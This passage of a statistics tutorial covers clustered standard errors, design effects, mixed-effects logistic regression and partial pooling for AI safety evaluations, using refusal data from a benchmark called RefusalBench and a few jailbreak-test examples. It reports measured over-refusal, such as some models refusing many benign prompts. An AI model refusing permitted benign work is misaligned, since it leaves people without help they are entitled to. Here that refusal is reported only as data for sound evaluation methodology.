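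| Answers to each of 20 prompts | Total answers | Design effect | Effective number | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| 5 | 100 | 3 | 33 | 26% |
| 10 | 200 | 5.5 | 36 | 40% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 25.5 | 39 | 70% |

The last column uses the normal approximation. With ρ = 0.5, answers to these 20 prompts can't provide more information than 40 independent answers, however many are collected. Going from five answers per prompt to 50 adds about six effective observations, but it makes false alarms nearly three times as common if the analyst ignores the clustering.

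This analysis applies to the generalised rate. For testing whether the average on these particular 20 prompts differs from 50%, the true standard error is 1.1 points, and treating the answers as independent slightly overestimates it.

### Clustered standard errors

The design effect needs a value for ρ and works best with clusters of equal size. The clustered standard error needs neither. For N observations with average s̄, the analyst subtracts s̄ from each observation and adds up the deviations within each cluster. The formula squares these cluster sums and adds them over the clusters:

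SE = √(Σ (sum of deviations in cluster)²) / N

Model A in the first section's table answered each of its four items five times, always refusing two of the items and never refusing the other two. Its average refusal rate is 0.5, so the deviations from that average add up to 2.5 or −2.5 for each item. The squares of these four sums add up to 25, so the standard error is √25/20 = 0.25, or the 25 points in the table. Treating the 20 answers as independent would have given 11 points.

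Miller writes the same quantity as the sum of the ordinary variance and the products of deviations for every pair of observations in the same cluster. If the observations in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error increases. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error is close to the ordinary one.

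The formula requires independent clusters, so the clusters should be the largest groups that share something. In RefusalBench, these groups might be the 47 triples. Clustering by triple also accounts for agreement between repeated answers to a prompt, because those answers always fall in the same triple.

Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three capability tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from his ratios.

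| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Design effect | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,900 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective number of questions is only about a third of RACE-H's. MGSM is the most like a typical jailbreak test of the three, where the evaluator puts the same harmful request into ten different wrappers. MGSM's clusters are all the same size, so its ρ can be calculated directly from the design effect formula as (3.5 − 1)/9, or about 0.28.

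### Too few templates

The three tests above have hundreds of clusters. A set of jailbreak prompts may have ten.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured what happens when a fixed-length test draws on fewer and fewer templates. The problems came from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths questions in which each template has many variants. Qiu collected 64 answers to each problem from one small maths model and simulated 1,000 tests under each of four plans. Every test had 100 problems, 16 answers to each and the same mix of difficulty. To judge coverage, Qiu used the model's score on the whole pool of problems as the true value.

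| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, problems treated as independent | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide under every plan, because its formula does not depend on the templates. With ten templates, it missed the true score about half the time.

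In Qiu's data, ρ for problems from one template was about 0.74. The design effect therefore predicts that the standard deviation with ten templates will be √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.8 times that with 100, but the observed ratio was 3.5. The pool has only 250 templates, so results from a test that uses 100 of them vary less than the formula assumes. This lowers the baseline standard deviation (2.7) and raises the ratio. Qiu shows that the formula, adjusted for the limited pool, predicts the ratio to within a few percent in the typical case.

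A shared source can also matter much less than this. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, ρ for tasks from the same repository was typically about 0.03. The standard deviation was 9.0 points for 40 tasks from two repositories, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks chosen at random. Jailbreak prompts from one template are probably more like the maths variants than the programming tasks, because whether the attack works can depend mostly on the template, but this is a guess that has not been measured.

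The last column of the table comes from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole templates and is closely related to the clustered standard error. It did much better than the ordinary interval but still covered the true rate only 85% of the time with ten templates. Coverage is too low because clustered methods estimate the spread between clusters from the few clusters in the test. The cluster averages lie closer to their own mean than to the true rate, which makes the estimated spread too small on average. The multiplier of 1.96 also doesn't account for the uncertainty in that estimate. With equal clusters whose averages follow a normal distribution, an interval of 1.96 clustered standard errors covers the true rate about 90% of the time with ten clusters and 81% with four. Coverage can be worse on real data, particularly when failures are rare. If one template in 20 makes the model fail,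 a sample of ten templates will include no such template 60% of the time, and the data will then contain no evidence that they exist.

In the most extreme case, Qiu drew all 40 programming tasks from a single repository. Resampling one cluster always returns the same cluster, so the interval had zero width and 0% coverage.

Bowyer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulation. They gave each simulated model an overall pass rate θ and drew its pass rate in each cluster from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution, with mean θ. A small d makes pass rates vary widely between clusters. Here ρ equals 1/(1 + d), and since they drew d from a distribution with a mean of 1, ρ was often 0.5 or more. In small samples, neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave intervals with the right coverage. Only a Bayesian method that assumed the same clustered structure and estimated θ and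 d together gave the right coverage across their sample sizes of 3 to 100.

As in the simpler simulation, the Bayesian method had the advantage of priors that matched how the data were generated. Its coverage was still close to correct when the distribution of θ was varied, but these checks concerned the overall rate and not d, which controls how much the clusters differ. With five or ten clusters, the data contain little information about d, so the interval depends heavily on the prior for d.

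Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available frequentist alternative for clustered pass-fail data. Econometricians have developed small-sample corrections to clustered standard errors, but Qiu notes that these, while helpful, still rely on the clusters in the sample. Qiu instead proposes estimating ρ from other data, such as a pilot study or earlier models' results on the same benchmark, and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On the maths problems, this restored coverage for the concentrated plans to between 93% and 98%. Coverage was lower for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, at 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten.

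Both remedies use information from outside the test, one through a prior and the other through a pilot, and both can fail if that information doesn't fit the model being tested. The value of ρ varied considerably across the 129 systems with SWE-bench results, and Qiu treats it as a property of a particular model on a particular benchmark. If the budget allows, writing more templates is safer than correcting for having too few. With ρ at 0.74 and 20 templates, going from five problems per template to ten lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

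### RefusalBench's correlation of 0.022

Weidener and colleagues report that ρ for answers to the same prompt is about 0.022. They conclude that clustered standard errors are enough and that they don't need a full model with random effects (deviations specific to each prompt). The figure is hard to reproduce, and it doesn't mean that repeated answers in RefusalBench are almost independent.

The paper gives the variance between prompts as 0.405 on the log-odds scale. The usual way to turn this into a correlation is to imagine that a model refuses whenever a hidden score passes a threshold. In logistic regression, the random part of that score has a variance of π²/3, or 3.29, so

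ρ = 0.405 / (0.405 + 3.29) = 0.11,

which is five times the reported value. To get 0.022 from 0.405, the denominator would have to be about 18.4. The paper calls its denominator "total outcome variance" and gives no value for it.

The reported ρ may be on the 0-or-1 scale of the outcomes. The refusal rates in the three risk tiers were 20.0%, 33.6% and 41.8%, and these differences alone account for 3.7% of the variance in the outcomes. Prompts must account for at least as much, because every prompt belongs to one tier. A value of 2.2% is possible if the effects of tier and task area were removed first, but the paper doesn't describe it that way. A second analysis in the paper gives a variance of 0.85 between prompts and 2.70 between models. On the hidden-score scale, the prompts' share is therefore 0.85/(0.85 + 2.70 + 3.29), or 0.12.

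Even a true value of 0.022 would matter for an average over all the models. The main analysis has 90 answers per prompt, five from each of 18 models, so the design effect would be 1 + 89 × 0.022, or about 3.

The more serious problem is that the figure pools all the models. Suppose one model always refuses the odd-numbered prompts and never the even-numbered ones, and a second model does the reverse. Every prompt then has a pooled refusal rate of 50%, so the variance between prompts is zero. But within each model ρ is 1, and five answers to a prompt give no more information than one. The prompts that DeepSeek R1 refuses in RefusalBench show a mild version of this pattern, as they tend to be ones that the four Anthropic models answer, with correlations between −0.23 and −0.33. Pooling also adds the large differences between models to the denominator, which are unrelated to whether one model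 repeats itself.

The paper's comparison of three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus gives a better idea of the clustering within one model. Between versions 4.6 and 4.7, the majority answer changed from compliance to refusal on 23 prompts. Weidener and colleagues count 112 new refusals, close to the 115 there would be if all five answers to each of these prompts had changed together.

Opus 4.5 and 4.6 disagreed in only six of 703 matched trials, so they can be treated as two runs of one model. Two answers to a prompt with refusal probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the within-item variance is about half the disagreement rate, or less if the two versions really differ. Even if all six disagreements were among the roughly 235 trials on benign prompts, the within-item variance there would be only about 0.013. Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of the time on benign prompts, so the total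 variance is 0.329 × 0.671 = 0.221, and ρ is at least 1 − 0.013/0.221 ≈ 0.94.

The design effect for five answers per prompt is then about 4.8, so the 235 answers give about as much information as 49 independent ones, hardly more than the number of prompts, 47. The paper's Wilson interval for Opus 4.5 on benign prompts runs from 27.2% to 39.2%. An interval meant to cover new benign prompts should run from about 21% to 47%. Other models' answers to the same prompt may well vary more. Nearly all of the Anthropic refusals carry the same reason code, and the authors suspect they come from a filter outside the model, which would treat a given prompt the same way each time.

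## Logistic regression on individual answers

The intervals so far describe one rate at a time, but an evaluator usually wants to know how refusals depend on several factors at once, such as the model, the risk tier and the prompt. Logistic regression models the log-odds of refusal for each answer as a sum of effects.

### Model and tier effects

The simplest useful regression has one effect for the model and one for the tier:

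log-odds of refusal = intercept + model effect + tier effect

The intercept is the log-odds of refusal for a reference model on a reference tier, and each effect is a difference from that reference. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, finds the coefficients that make the observed 0s and 1s most probable.

For example, RefusalBench has about 235 answers per tier from each of two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and xAI's Grok 4.20. With GPT-5.4 Mini on benign prompts as the reference, the refusal rates that Weidener and colleagues report give an intercept of −4.39 and effects of 1.66 for Grok, 2.83 for the borderline tier and 4.13 for the dual-use tier. The prediction for Grok on borderline prompts is −4.39 + 1.66 + 2.83 = 0.10, which corresponds to a refusal rate of 52%.

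| Tier | GPT-5.4 Mini, observed | GPT-5.4 Mini, fitted | Grok 4.20, observed | Grok 4.20, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 4.3% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Borderline | 15.7% | 17.3% | 54.0% | 52.4% |
| Dual-use | 42.1% | 43.6% | 81.7% | 80.2% |

The Grok coefficient of 1.66 is a difference in log-odds, so the odds ratio is e^1.66, or 5.3. The odds that Grok refuses are therefore 5.3 times the odds that GPT-5.4 Mini refuses in every tier. The same coefficient raises the probability of refusal by 5 percentage points on benign prompts (from 1.2% to 6.1%) and by 35 points on borderline ones (from 17.3% to 52.4%).

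The table also shows that this regression is wrong for the benign tier, where Grok refuses slightly less often than GPT-5.4 Mini. With only one model effect, the gap in log-odds has to be the same on every tier. Adding a separate model effect for each tier (an interaction) fixes this and gives odds ratios of 0.7, 6.3 and 6.1.

Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. In a regression on the Anthropic models' answers to benign prompts, Weidener and colleagues find an odds ratio of 45.5 for enzyme design relative to structure prediction, and they describe enzyme design prompts as 45.5 times more likely to be refused. The refusal rates are 83.6% for enzyme design and 10.1% for structure prediction, so enzyme design prompts are about 8 times as likely to be refused.

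### Random intercepts and random slopes

Two prompts in the same tier can get very different responses. A random intercept allows for this by adding a deviation uᵢ for each item i:

log-odds of refusal = intercept + model effect + tier effect + uᵢ

A positive uᵢ means that all the models refuse item i more often than is typical for its tier. The regression treats the uᵢ as draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and estimates that distribution's variance, rather than estimating a free coefficient for each of the 141 prompts.

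Weidener and colleagues fitted a regression with random intercepts for prompts and models, which gave the variances mentioned earlier of 0.85 between prompts and 2.70 between models. The standard deviations are therefore 0.92 and 1.64. A prompt one standard deviation above average raises a 20% refusal rate to 39%, while a model one standard deviation above average raises the same 20% to 56%.

The random intercept moves every model in the same direction, so it can't represent a prompt that DeepSeek R1 refuses and the Anthropic models answer. Representing such a prompt requires a further deviation vᵢₘ for each combination of item i and model m. Psychologists call this a random slope, because the effect of a predictor (which model is answering) varies from item to item. In the notation of the R package lme4, `(1 | item)` adds a random intercept, and `(1 + model | item)` adds both a random intercept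 and random slopes.

| Term | Meaning for refusals | Data that identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Model effect | How much more one model refuses than another | Both models' answers, preferably to the same items |
| Tier effect | How much more often models refuse riskier prompts | Several items in each tier |
| Item intercept | How much more all models refuse an item than its tier suggests | Several answers per item, from any mix of models and trials |
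| Item-by-model deviation | How one model departs from its usual pattern on one item | Repeated trials of the same model on the same item |

The last row needs the most data, because each model has to be given the same prompt several times. If Grok refuses a prompt once and GPT-5.4 Mini answers it once, the two may differ on that prompt, or both may refuse it half the time and have differed here by chance. If Grok refused all five times and GPT-5.4 Mini answered all five times, that would be strong evidence of a real difference.

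Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) faced this limit in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, where they analysed public results for AI agents. An agent's score depends on the task, the language model and the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools). Few combinations of the three had more than one run, so they couldn't separate the three-way deviation from the randomness of a single answer, and left the two combined. They also warn that a prior can produce an estimate for a comparison with little data but can't replace the missing data.

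The variances show which kind of extra data would help. Hardy and colleagues found that differences between scaffolds limited the reliability of many of their model rankings. Reliability is measured from 0 to 1, and even infinitely many more tasks of the same kind would have raised a ranking's reliability by at most 0.097.

### Counting every row

An ordinary logistic regression has no item term and assumes that all rows are independent given the model and tier. Fitting it to every trial repeats the error of counting trials as items, and the output does not show the problem.

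The regression behind the 45.5 figure has this fault. It also compares benign protocol-design prompts with benign structure-prediction prompts and gives an odds ratio of 2.97, with a 95% interval from 1.34 to 6.57 and p = 0.007. The rates correspond to 25 refusals in 100 answers and 10 in 99. For independent answers, the standard error of a log odds ratio is

√(1/25 + 1/75 + 1/10 + 1/89) = 0.41

and this reproduces the published interval exactly. But the 199 answers come from ten prompts, five in each task area, with four models answering each prompt five times.

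Claude Opus 4.7 refused two structure-prediction prompts that Opus 4.6 answered, and at five trials per prompt, these account for all 10 refusals in that area. The 25 protocol-design refusals would fit if all four models always refused one prompt and Opus 4.7 also always refused another. Opus 4.7 would then have refused two of the five prompts in each area, and the difference of 15 refusals between the areas would come entirely from the other three models refusing one protocol-design prompt.

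Under that pattern, the clustered standard errors of the two rates are 17.3 and 5.5 percentage points. Dividing each by p(1 − p) converts it to the log-odds scale, giving 0.92 and 0.61, so the log odds ratio has a standard error of √(0.92² + 0.61²) = 1.10. The interval for the odds ratio now runs from 0.34 to 26, and is probably still too narrow with only five prompts on each side. Because it already includes 1, the data don't establish a difference between the two areas.

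### Cluster-robust errors or random effects

The calculation above is a simple example of the first remedy, which keeps the coefficients but replaces their standard errors. The software uses the clustered formula from the previous section, with deviations from the predicted outcomes (weighted by the predictors) instead of deviations from the average. Generalised estimating equations (GEE) extend this method by letting the analyst specify a "working" correlation between answers in a cluster, which affects how much weight each answer gets. The robust standard errors remain valid in large samples even if the specified correlation is wrong.

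As with averages, these methods need many independent clusters but no assumption about how answers within a cluster are related. The analyst must still choose the clusters, and choosing them poorly can matter more than the choice of method.

In their main regression, Weidener and colleagues estimated the effect of the provider, controlling for task area and tier. The odds of refusal were 21.03 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. Clustering by prompt gave a 95% interval of 14.58 to 30.34. Clustering by model, using GEE, gave an interval of 5.70 to 77.55, which is 3.6 times as wide on the log scale. The point estimate didn't change, as happens when the working correlation is zero.

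The first interval assumes that a model's answers to different prompts are unrelated once its provider group is known. But models in the same group can differ widely: the "others" include Kimi K2.6, which refuses 94.6% of the time, and Amazon Nova Pro, which refuses 0.4% of the time. Weidener and colleagues call the wider interval "the honest answer", and it is the better of the two. It is still based on 18 clusters, only four of them from Anthropic, and doesn't account for all 18 models having answered the same prompts.

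Random effects, the second remedy, can include both prompts and models in one regression, but they require more assumptions. The deviations should be roughly normally distributed and unrelated to the predictors, and the regression must include every deviation that matters. The coefficient's meaning also changes slightly, because it now compares two models on the same item rather than on the average over items.

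In return, random effects make use of the fact that models answered the same questions. The documentation for vitals, an evaluation package from tidyverse, explains this with the variance of a difference between two scores A and B:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Hard questions tend to lower both scores, so the covariance is usually positive. Ignoring it makes the comparison look less precise than it is. Ignoring clustering can therefore make a standard error too large as well as too small.

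The same page gives an example in which three models each answered 25 programming questions three times, analysed using a regression with a random intercept for each question. The standard error for comparing one pair of models fell from 0.52 with one run to 0.39 with all three. Using three times as many independent questions, with one run of each, would have lowered it to about 0.30.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

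Psychologists had this argument half a century ago. Herbert Clark (1973), in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, objected to experiments in which, say, 30 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs. Researchers tested whether the result would hold for new people but treated the words as if no others existed, and then drew conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. Clark proposed a statistic that combines F₁, from an analysis averaged over words, with F₂, from an analysis averaged over people:

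min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

It is always smaller than either, so an effect has to be fairly consistent across both people and words to reach significance. In a safety evaluation, prompts take the place of words.

Florian Jaeger's *Categorical Data Analysis* (2008) extended the argument to yes-or-no outcomes. Psychologists commonly ran analyses of variance on percentages, and Jaeger showed that this could produce spurious results, even after the usual corrective transformation. He recommended logistic regression with random effects for people and items, which accounts for both sources of variation in one analysis.

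The next dispute was about random slopes. Barr, Levy, Scheepers and Tily (2013), in *Random Effects Structure for Confirmatory Hypothesis Testing*, simulated experiments where the effect of interest varied across people and items. They found that regressions with only random intercepts produced too many false positives, and they advised researchers testing a hypothesis to include every random slope the design allows, which they called the maximal structure.

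Two largely overlapping groups of researchers replied. *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (Bates, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015) argued that the maximal structure is often too complex for the data, so the fitting algorithm fails to converge or returns variances of zero. *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues, 2017) showed by simulation that when the slopes vary little, including them reduces the power to detect real effects and gives little extra protection against false ones. It recommended choosing the structure by how well it fits the data. These studies mostly simulated continuous outcomes such as reading times. Pass-fail answers carry less information per row, so convergence problems are likely to be worse in safety data.

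Leaving out the slope can make false positives much more common. Suppose two models both refuse about half the time and don't differ on average, but their difference varies across items with a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. By a rough calculation, a regression without slopes will produce a false positive in about 12% of studies, instead of 5%, with five answers per item from each model, and in about 47% with 50 answers. The rate rises because extra answers reduce the only uncertainty that the regression includes, but don't reduce the variation across items.

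This may affect a recent audit, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, in which Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 prompts from two safety and bias benchmarks to ChatGPT's web interface and OpenAI's matching API. They ran each prompt three times per condition, with and without web search. Their regressions have a random intercept for each prompt but no random slopes for interface or search. They report a small but statistically significant difference in accuracy between the interfaces on one of the benchmarks. They also found that prompts refused in one setting were often answered in another, which suggests that the effect of the setting varies by prompt. Three runs per condition would have allowed them to estimate that variation.

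For safety evaluations, Barr and colleagues' advice seems the better default when the claim is about new prompts and the design includes repeated trials. If the claim is only about the prompts in the test, variation across them is not a source of error, and the random slopes matter much less.

### Partial pooling

Random effects also change the estimates for individual groups. Suppose a jailbreak test covers many categories of harm, and the model fails two of the five prompts in one category, a failure rate of 40%. If the other categories average 10%, the true rate for this category may be near 40%, but the two failures could also plausibly be bad luck. A model with random effects gives an estimate between 10% and 40%, which is called partial pooling.

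The arithmetic is simplest with a Beta distribution for the category rates. If the other categories have a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 6.5 points, the prior is Beta(2, 18) and the estimate is (2 + 2)/(20 + 5) = 16%. If the standard deviation is instead 12 points, the prior is about Beta(0.5, 4.5) and the estimate is 25%.

| Failures in the category | Rate on its own | Other categories similar (spread 6.5 points) | Other categories varied (spread 12 points) |
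|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 5 | 40% | 16% | 25% |
| 8 in 20 | 40% | 25% | 34% |
| 40 in 100 | 40% | 35% | 39% |

A regression with normally distributed deviations does the same on the log-odds scale and estimates their spread from the data. The pull is strong when a category has few prompts and when the other categories have similar results.

On average across all categories, these estimates are closer to the true rates than the separate rates are. But a safety team may care most about the category that differs from the rest. If the category with two failures contains a new kind of attack, there's little reason to think its rate resembles the others, and an estimate of 16% could hide a serious weakness. The regression can include a term for the kind of attack, or the team can test more prompts in that category.

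### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute has built a software package around partial pooling. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present it in *HiBayES* as a general framework for evaluation statistics and claim that it gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. They argue that "flat" analyses, which instead treat each benchmark or category separately, lead to overconfident conclusions.

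In their first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The regression is, in simplified form:

correct answers in domain j ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)
log-odds of pⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ)
σ ~ HalfNormal(0.1)

The mean μ has a fairly wide prior. The prior on σ is HalfNormal(0.1), the positive half of a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1, which puts about 95% of its weight on values below 0.2.

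The fit gives 47% correct on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). The textbook 95% intervals from a flat analysis are practically the same, at 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%. Luettgau and colleagues take the much smaller standard errors of the flat analysis as a sign that it is overconfident, but they are comparing single standard errors with 95% intervals, which always extend about two standard errors on each side of the estimate.

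HiBayES puts overall performance midway between the two domains, while the pooled rate is 78% because most of the questions test reasoning. A plain average of the two domain rates, 65.5%, would also give the domains equal weight, so the HiBayES figure differs from the pooled rate mainly because it estimates a different quantity.

The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. Flat t-tests and HiBayES both find differences on DS-1000, a coding test, and BoolQ, a reading test. UK AISI's *HiBayES* page, a summary for general readers, describes the two sets of results as similar. Both the Bayesian intervals and ordinary confidence intervals for a difference show its size, although Luettgau and colleagues say that only the Bayesian intervals do.

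The third example is closer to safety work with agents. Four models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for AI assistants, about ten times at each setting, giving 11,650 results. On most tasks a model either always passed or always failed. A binomial regression with one intercept per task fits such data badly, so Luettgau and colleagues let each combination of task, model and setting have its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution. These separate rates are another form of the item-by-model deviation. The Beta version had a better WAIC than the binomial one. WAIC estimates how well a regression will predict new data.

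They also conclude from WAIC that the amount of reasoning a model does affects its success. However, the regression they use as the null hypothesis both omits reasoning effort and is binomial, so it differs in two ways from the regression with the best WAIC. Better evidence comes from the estimated effects of reasoning, which were clearly positive for o3-mini at all difficulty levels and for o1 on all but the hardest tasks.

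None of the three examples tests the claim about small samples, because each has thousands of answers. There is also no simulation in which the truth is known. We can estimate what would happen with 20 answers per domain. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got 9 of 20 coding questions and 17 of 20 reasoning questions right, close to its true rates.

| Analysis | Coding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rates | 45% | 85% |
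| HiBayES regression, σ ~ HalfNormal(0.1) | about 63% | about 65% |
| Same regression, σ ~ HalfNormal(1) | about 50% | about 78% |

The published prior makes large differences between domains unlikely, and 40 answers are too few to outweigh it. The estimates would be stable, but they would hide a real gap of 37 points. With 8,000 answers, the same prior did no visible harm. Luettgau and colleagues call such priors mildly informative, which is fair only for the large samples they used.

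Their equivalence rule is also risky in small samples. They call two models' performance equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely within the other's. If two models each refuse 10 of 20 prompts, their intervals are identical, about 30% to 70% under a flat prior. They would therefore count as equivalent, even though a true difference of 25 points in either direction would be plausible.

Bowyer and colleagues' hierarchical method did well in small samples, but the priors they used matched the data. With 20 answers per category, the prior on σ is likely to determine much of the result.

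### Models that always or never refuse

Ordinary logistic regression fails when a predictor perfectly predicts the outcome for some group, a problem called separation. In RefusalBench, the Anthropic models refused benign prompts on stability optimisation all 60 times (three prompts, four models, five trials). The log-odds of a 100% rate are infinite, so a larger coefficient always fits slightly better, and the algorithm stops at an arbitrary large value. The coefficient is typically 15 or 20, with a standard error in the hundreds or thousands. The usual test then gives a non-significant result, even though the difference may be the clearest in the data. Weidener and colleagues rightly list this odds ratio as not estimable.

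David Firth (1993), in *Bias Reduction of Maximum Likelihood Estimates*, proposed a correction that also solves this problem. Instead of the log-likelihood alone, the software maximises

log-likelihood + ½ log |I|

where |I| is the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. The extra term shrinks as fitted probabilities approach 0 or 1, so the estimates stay finite. For a single group, the correction amounts to adding half a refusal and half a non-refusal. The 60 refusals in 60 answers become 60.5 to 0.5, a rate of 99.2%, and the odds ratio against structure prediction is about 1,030.

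Firth's correction doesn't account for clustering. If each of the three prompts counts as one observation, the corrected odds are 3.5 to 0.5 and the rate is 87.5%. The corrected estimate depends mostly on how many observations the analyst counts.

The Bayesian alternative is to use a weakly informative prior. In *A Weakly Informative Default Prior Distribution for Logistic and Other Regression Models*, Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) suggested putting the predictors on a common scale, then giving each coefficient a Cauchy prior centred on 0 with scale 2.5. They reasoned that effects larger than 5 on the log-odds scale, enough to move a rate from 1% to 50%, are rare in most fields. Such effects are more common in refusal data, where one model can always refuse a prompt that another never refuses, so a wider prior may be appropriate.

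Weidener and colleagues refitted their provider regression without the dual-use tier, where the Anthropic models refused every prompt, and gave separation as the reason. The odds ratio fell from 21.03 to 12.91. But the full regression wasn't separated, because it used a single provider effect for all tiers and the Anthropic models answered many benign prompts. Its estimate was therefore finite. The refusal rates in each tier show that the drop has another cause.

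| Tier | Anthropic models | Other models | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 43.8% | 12.9% | 5.3 |
| Borderline | 93.1% | 16.5% | 68 |
| Dual-use | 100% | 25.2% | infinite |

The estimates 21.03 and 12.91 each pool provider effects that differ enormously between tiers. Given these rates, the regression should include a separate provider effect for each tier. Separation would appear only in that regression, and Firth's correction or a prior would keep its dual-use coefficient finite without discarding a third of the data.

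### Checking the fit

A regression with random effects can return plausible coefficients even when the fit has failed. Bayesian software explores the posterior with several chains of random draws, and Luettgau and colleagues run four. They check that there are no or almost no "divergences" (places where the algorithm lost accuracy), that the R̂ statistic is close to 1.00, which indicates that the chains agree, and that there are at least as many effective draws as one chain contains. Non-Bayesian software can warn that the fit failed to converge or that it is "singular", meaning that a variance is estimated as exactly zero. A singular fit often means that the regression has more random slopes than the data can support.

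Good convergence only means that the software solved the equations it was given. To check whether those were the right equations, the analyst compares predicted and observed rates for each model in each tier. The error for Grok on benign prompts was found this way.

It also helps to check whether a regression predicts how consistent the answers are. A regression with Weidener and colleagues' variance of 0.85 between prompts and no item-by-model deviations predicts that a model with Claude Opus 4.5's refusal rate of one third on benign prompts will give five identical answers to only about a quarter of those prompts. The near-perfect agreement between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 implies that nearly all of the prompts got five identical answers. A regression that underestimates consistency this much will give intervals for Opus 4.5 that are much too narrow for new prompts, even if its average refusal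 rate is exactly right.

The last check is to refit the model under different priors, especially for the variances, which control how much the estimates are pulled together. In the example with 20 answers per domain, changing one number in the prior moved the estimated gap between coding and reasoning from about 2 points to about 28. When a conclusion changes that much, the evaluator should report both fits or collect more data.

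## Logistic regression compared with averaged proportions

An evaluator can compare how often two models refuse by subtracting one model's average refusal rate from the other's, which gives a difference in percentage points, or by fitting a logistic regression, which gives an odds ratio. Statisticians disagree about which method to prefer for yes-or-no outcomes. Much of the disagreement is about assumptions, but the methods also estimate different quantities, so they can give very different impressions of the same data without either being wrong.

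### The case for averages

When two models answer the same n items, Miller takes the difference between their rates on each item and averages these n differences. The standard error of this average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n. If the items come in groups, the clustered formula given earlier can be applied to the differences.

The averaged-proportions method needs independent items (or clusters) and enough of them for the normal approximation. It doesn't assume any particular distribution of refusal rates over items, or that the gap between the models is the same on every item. If Grok 4.20 refuses some prompts that GPT-5.4 Mini answers and answers others that GPT-5.4 Mini refuses, the difference between the models varies more across items and the standard error grows. A logistic regression allows for this variation only if the analyst includes random slopes,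 and leaving them out can cause the false positives described in the previous section.

Percentage points are also easier to understand than odds ratios. "Model B refuses 11 more prompts in every 100" needs no explanation, but even specialists misread odds ratios, as happened with the value of 45.5 in RefusalBench.

In an experiment, assigning people at random to a treatment or a control group makes the difference between the groups' success rates a sound estimate of the treatment's effect. Freedman (2008) pointed out in *Randomization Does Not Justify Logistic Regression* that random assignment does not make the assumptions of logistic regression true. The log-odds may not be a simple sum of effects, and the treatment may help some people and harm others.

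Freedman simulated 1,000 experiments on a population of 5,000 for which those assumptions were false. The treatment multiplied the population's odds of success by 2.6, but the regression coefficient averaged 1.13, an odds ratio of 3.1. With a different covariate in the regression, the estimated odds ratio was about 20, although the true value was still below 3. He advised researchers to compare the plain rates first and to look for an explanation if a regression changes the conclusion.

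Model comparisons are usually simpler than these experiments because both models answer every item. The properties of the items are therefore identical for both models, whereas random assignment makes groups match only approximately.

*Logistic or linear?* (Gomila, 2021) recommends ordinary linear regression for estimating the effect of a treatment on a yes-or-no outcome. Without covariates, the treatment coefficient is the difference in the rate of "yes" outcomes between the treatment and control groups. Gomila considers linear regression safer than logistic when the model includes interactions or a separate intercept for each group, and supports this with simulations and data on 24,191 students in 56 schools. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet also advises linear regression for randomised trials with pass-or-fail outcomes.

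Freedman's objection also applies to linear regression with covariates. In *On Regression Adjustments in Experiments with Several Treatments* (2008), he warned that such adjustments are likely to introduce bias and that their usual standard errors are unreliable. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) adds that careful design can often improve precision as much as adjustment does. In an evaluation, giving both models the same items provides much of this improvement.

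### The case for regression

Linear regression can predict impossible rates. A linear regression on the RefusalBench results for GPT-5.4 Mini and Grok, with one effect for the model and one for the risk tier, predicts that GPT-5.4 Mini refuses −9% of benign prompts. The logistic version predicts 1.2%, and the observed rate was 4.3%. In notes on Gomila's paper, Khoudary cites a 2008 result by Horrace and Oaxaca that the bias of linear estimates grows with the share of predictions outside the range from 0 to 1. The notes also list the objection that the variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends on its rate, which makes ordinary standard errors wrong. Robust standard errors fix that problem in large samples, but they don't prevent impossible predictions.

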